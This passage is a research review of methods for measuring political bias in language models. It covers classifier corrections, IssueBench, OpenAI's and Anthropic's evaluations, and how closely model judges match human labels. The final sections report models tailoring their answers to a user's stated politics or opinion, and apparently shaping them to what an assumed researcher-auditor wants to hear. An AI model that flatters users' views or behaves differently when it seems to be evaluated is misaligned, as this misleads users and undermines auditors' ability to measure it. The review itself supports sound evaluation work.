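The correction needs error rates measured on the same kind of text. In the training-data study, the classifier labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right, but gave those labels to only 6% of the documents in Dolma 3, one of the datasets behind Olmo 3. Applying the error rates from the news articles to Dolma 3 would give a negative estimate of the number of partisan documents. This is probably because a typical web page is much less political than a typical news article, so the classifier rarely mistakes it for a partisan text. Error rates measured on one chatbot's answers may also not apply to another's.

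The correction also needs enough labels. If the 70% in the example came from 50 hand-labelled answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%, which would put the corrected number of right-leaning answers between 43 and 62. The uncertainty grows as the classifier gets closer to guessing, because different mixes of answers then produce nearly the same classifier totals. The correction also assumes that the human labels are right, and it fixes only the totals, without showing which answers the classifier got wrong.

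### News classifiers on generated news

Another approach compares generated texts with human ones. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, chose 2,100 news articles, 300 each on politics, business, sport, religion, LGBT issues, ecology and guns. From a summary of each article, nine models each wrote three new versions, one with no political instruction, one in a left-wing style and one in a right-wing style, for a total of 56,700 articles.

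Trhlik and Stenetorp trained two classifiers, RoBERTa and POLITICS, on Baly's articles and on German news translated into English. In tests, POLITICS put too many articles on the left and RoBERTa too many on the right, so they averaged the two. An article's score is the probability that it leans right minus the probability that it leans left, and the measure of bias is

shift = score of generated article − score of original article

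The subtraction removes any error that affects both articles equally. If the classifiers place every text 0.1 too far left, the shift stays the same.

Models trained to follow instructions mostly shifted to the left even without a political instruction, and asking them for a right-wing article usually moved the result only to about the center. Base models shifted much less. GPT-4 leaned furthest left, although Faulborn and colleagues found it near the center. The studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different tasks. A model may avoid taking sides when asked for its opinion, yet use left-leaning facts and phrases when it writes an article.

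The subtraction can't remove an error that affects only generated text. Classifiers trained on news tend to lose accuracy on unfamiliar sources, and a generated article doesn't come from any outlet. If its smooth, explanatory style resembles that of newspapers labelled left, it will appear to shift left whatever its politics. Sport was meant to be the control, since it is usually free of politics. Trhlik and Stenetorp report that the models leaned left on average in every news category. If that includes sport, part of the shift probably comes from style.

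As a check, they repeated the measurement with five language models as classifiers and found the same overall pattern. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the two trained classifiers explains the pattern, but language models could also associate that style with the left.

### IssueBench

Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench to test models on requests that people actually make. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about [issue]", from 1.77 million prompts in public collections of chatbot conversations. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, which gives 212 × 3 × 3,916, or about 2.49 million, prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates.

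A language model labels each answer's stance on the issue as only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against or only against, with a separate label for refusals. To choose this model, two of the researchers labelled 500 answers by hand, disagreeing on only 14, and then tested 13 language models with eight prompts each. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.77. Its score rises to 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" count as the same label, and it almost never confused support with opposition.

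IssueBench counts a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers have the same label, rather than subtracting one side from the other. Given neutrally worded issues, GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212. It was neutral on 69 of those and favored one side on 111. Some of these one-sided defaults are desirable, since the issues include domestic violence and white supremacy. To connect the results to party politics, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on 20 issues. All eight models, which date from 2024, were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

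*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) uses the same method to compare English with Chinese prompts on 60 issues involving the United States or China. On issues about China, 10.9% of DeepSeek-V3's English answers were entirely favorable, compared with 30.2% of its Chinese ones. A judge that rated answers more favorably in Chinese could produce such a difference by itself, so Lim and Röttger tested six candidate judges on 250 hand-labelled answers in each language. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a macro-F1 of 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese. Similar overall scores don't rule out different kinds of mistakes in the two languages, but these are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 19 points.

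### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

AI companies now publish bias scores for their own models. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", told US agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality, which made neutrality commercially important. The table compares OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) with Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

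| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500: five questions with different slants on each of 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics |
| What the grader scores | Five kinds of bias in each answer | Even-handedness across a pair, mention of opposing views, refusals |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Check on the grader | Model answers that OpenAI prepared as a reference | Two other language models as graders |

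OpenAI's grader penalizes an answer for dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1 (most biased). The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, of which o3 had the worst score, 0.138. Emotionally charged liberal questions produced more bias than emotionally charged conservative ones.

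The score has no direction, so it can't show whether a model leans left or right. OpenAI used the reference answers to check the grader while refining the grader's instructions, but didn't publish how often the grader agreed with people. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of answers were political, up to 1% of those could be biased under the same estimate.

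Anthropic's grader compares a model's answers to two opposing requests, such as one for an argument in favor of the Democrats' health policy and one for an argument in favor of the Republicans'. A model is not even-handed if it writes three careful paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's own standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any standing instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results.

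On the same pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's 94% of the time. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed 85% of the time. These percentages include agreement by chance. The six models averaged a pass rate of about 90%, and if each grader passed pairs at that rate, 92% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.56.

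The two graders also applied different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a test on 250 prompts in which the graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. Claude failed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got clearly better arguments, but GPT-5 sometimes passed them. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strict the grader is.

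The two companies' scores aren't interchangeable. A model that offered its own opinions, some liberal and some conservative, would lose points on OpenAI's evaluation but could score well on Anthropic's if it put equal effort into both sides' requests.

### How well judges match people

Studies validate their judge models against anywhere from a few dozen to hundreds of human labels. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, collected 3,117 answers from nine models on 24 issues, such as the status of Crimea and Kashmir. Llama 3 8B labelled the answers, with Grok-3-mini as a second judge so that Llama did not evaluate itself. A human check of 60 labels found 58 correct, but with so small a sample the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 99%. The task was also fairly easy, since many prompts listed two sides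 and asked which was justified.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues had 13 models comment on short news items for users with different politics. Three language models rated each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers used the average. Three people then rated 100 of the comments on a seven-point scale. The average human and model ratings correlated at 0.626, so each accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other.

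| Study | Judge | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulborn and colleagues | Classifier trained on 1,320 answers | 264 answers | Macro-F1 0.93 on the 182 it kept |
| Röttger and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 500 answers | Macro-F1 0.77, or 0.88 with merged labels |
| Lim and Röttger | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 500 answers | Macro-F1 0.81 |
| Alali and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, with Grok-3-mini | 60 answers | 97% correct |
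| Fu and colleagues | Average of three models | 100 answers | Correlation 0.626 |

The 0.626 correlation probably understates how well the judges did in the study as a whole. Fu and colleagues took all 100 comments from the condition where the user stated both a political identity and an opinion, and the judges agreed least in that condition. When the user revealed neither, each pair of judges ranked the answers almost identically (a rank correlation of at least 0.91). Inconsistent human ratings would also lower the 0.626 figure.

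A correlation also stays the same if an error shifts every rating by the same amount, so it can support claims about which answers lean further right than others, but not about where the center is.

### Judges that share the model's lean

Many judges are also among the models being tested, or are closely related to them. Llama 3.1 70B graded its own answers in IssueBench, GPT-5 thinking graded its own in OpenAI's evaluation, and two of the three judges used by Fu and colleagues were also among the 13 models they tested. If a judge and the model it grades both lean left, the judge may label a mildly left-wing answer neutral, and the score will not reflect that bias.

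Using a judge from another company, as Lim and Röttger did, removes the risk that a model favors its own text. But the judge can still share a political lean common to most models. The eight models in IssueBench, from four developers, had strikingly similar biases. A panel of judges has the same limitation, and so does Anthropic's check with GPT-5, because graders can agree by making the same mistake.

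Measuring changes instead of positions is a better answer. Suppose a judge's center is two points to the left of the public's, and a model's answer moves from −2 to +3 when the user claims to be conservative. The judge will rate the answers 0 and +5. Both ratings are two points too far right, but the five-point change between them is correct. Fu and colleagues rely on this argument, as do Trhlik and Stenetorp when they subtract the score of the human article. The argument fails if the judge is more sensitive on one side of the scale than on the other, which Fu and colleagues say they can't rule out.

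It also helps to ask a narrower question, such as whether a blog post praises or attacks capitalism rather than whether it is left-wing, because the answer depends less on where the judge places the political center. This is probably one reason IssueBench's judge so rarely confused support with opposition. Researchers would still have to decide which stances count as left or right, but they could do so openly and once per issue.

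Trhlik and Stenetorp found that each judge rated its own articles as leaning further in the direction that it found the models' articles leaned on average, so the judges did not understate the lean of their own writing. They did differ in where they put the center. Llama 2 Chat placed articles further right than the other judges did, and Mistral Chat placed them further left. These models are old, so newer judges need to be tested separately. One option is to give a judge pairs of mirror-image answers, with the parties and policies swapped, and check whether the two ratings are equally far from zero.

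### The auditor's apparent politics

The score can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models the 500 survey questions that most divide American Democrats and Republicans. They began some prompts with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat". The table shows how often a model's answer was closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans.

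| Stated identity of the asker | Closer to Democrats, range across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left on Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure. They argue that models already assume the usual auditor wants a left-leaning answer, so a progressive introduction adds little. When they asked models to describe the person behind the questions, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked what answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a stated progressive and 19% for a stated conservative.

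A simpler explanation for part of the shift is that a model may take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly contributes. They also tried introductions with no stated politics. Models gave a student doing civics homework nearly the same answers as an unidentified asker, and gave a retiree and an "ordinary American" answers only slightly further right. Most of the default lean therefore doesn't seem to depend on the asker looking like a researcher. The default lean shows how a model answers people who reveal no politics, which may be quite different from how it answers a user it knows to be conservative.

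Törnberg and Schimmel used only fixed-choice questions, and models often cited that format as a sign that a researcher was asking. Requests for a blog post or a poem, as in IssueBench, don't provide that clue. But models can still adapt to the user when they write free text. In Fu and colleagues' study, a description of the user's political type moved the written comments of all 13 models toward that type's usual views. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved by as much as 9 points on the 20-point scale for right-leaning users and 7 for left-leaning ones, while the difference between the extremes was only 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 and 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B.

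A user's stated opinion had a separate effect. The models that responded most to a user's identity tended to respond least to an opinion from a user who revealed no identity (a rank correlation of −0.76), and Kimi K2.5 moved away from the opinion. An audit that varies only opinion or only identity would therefore miss much of the adaptation in some models. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend repeating the same questions with several stated identities and publishing the score for each.
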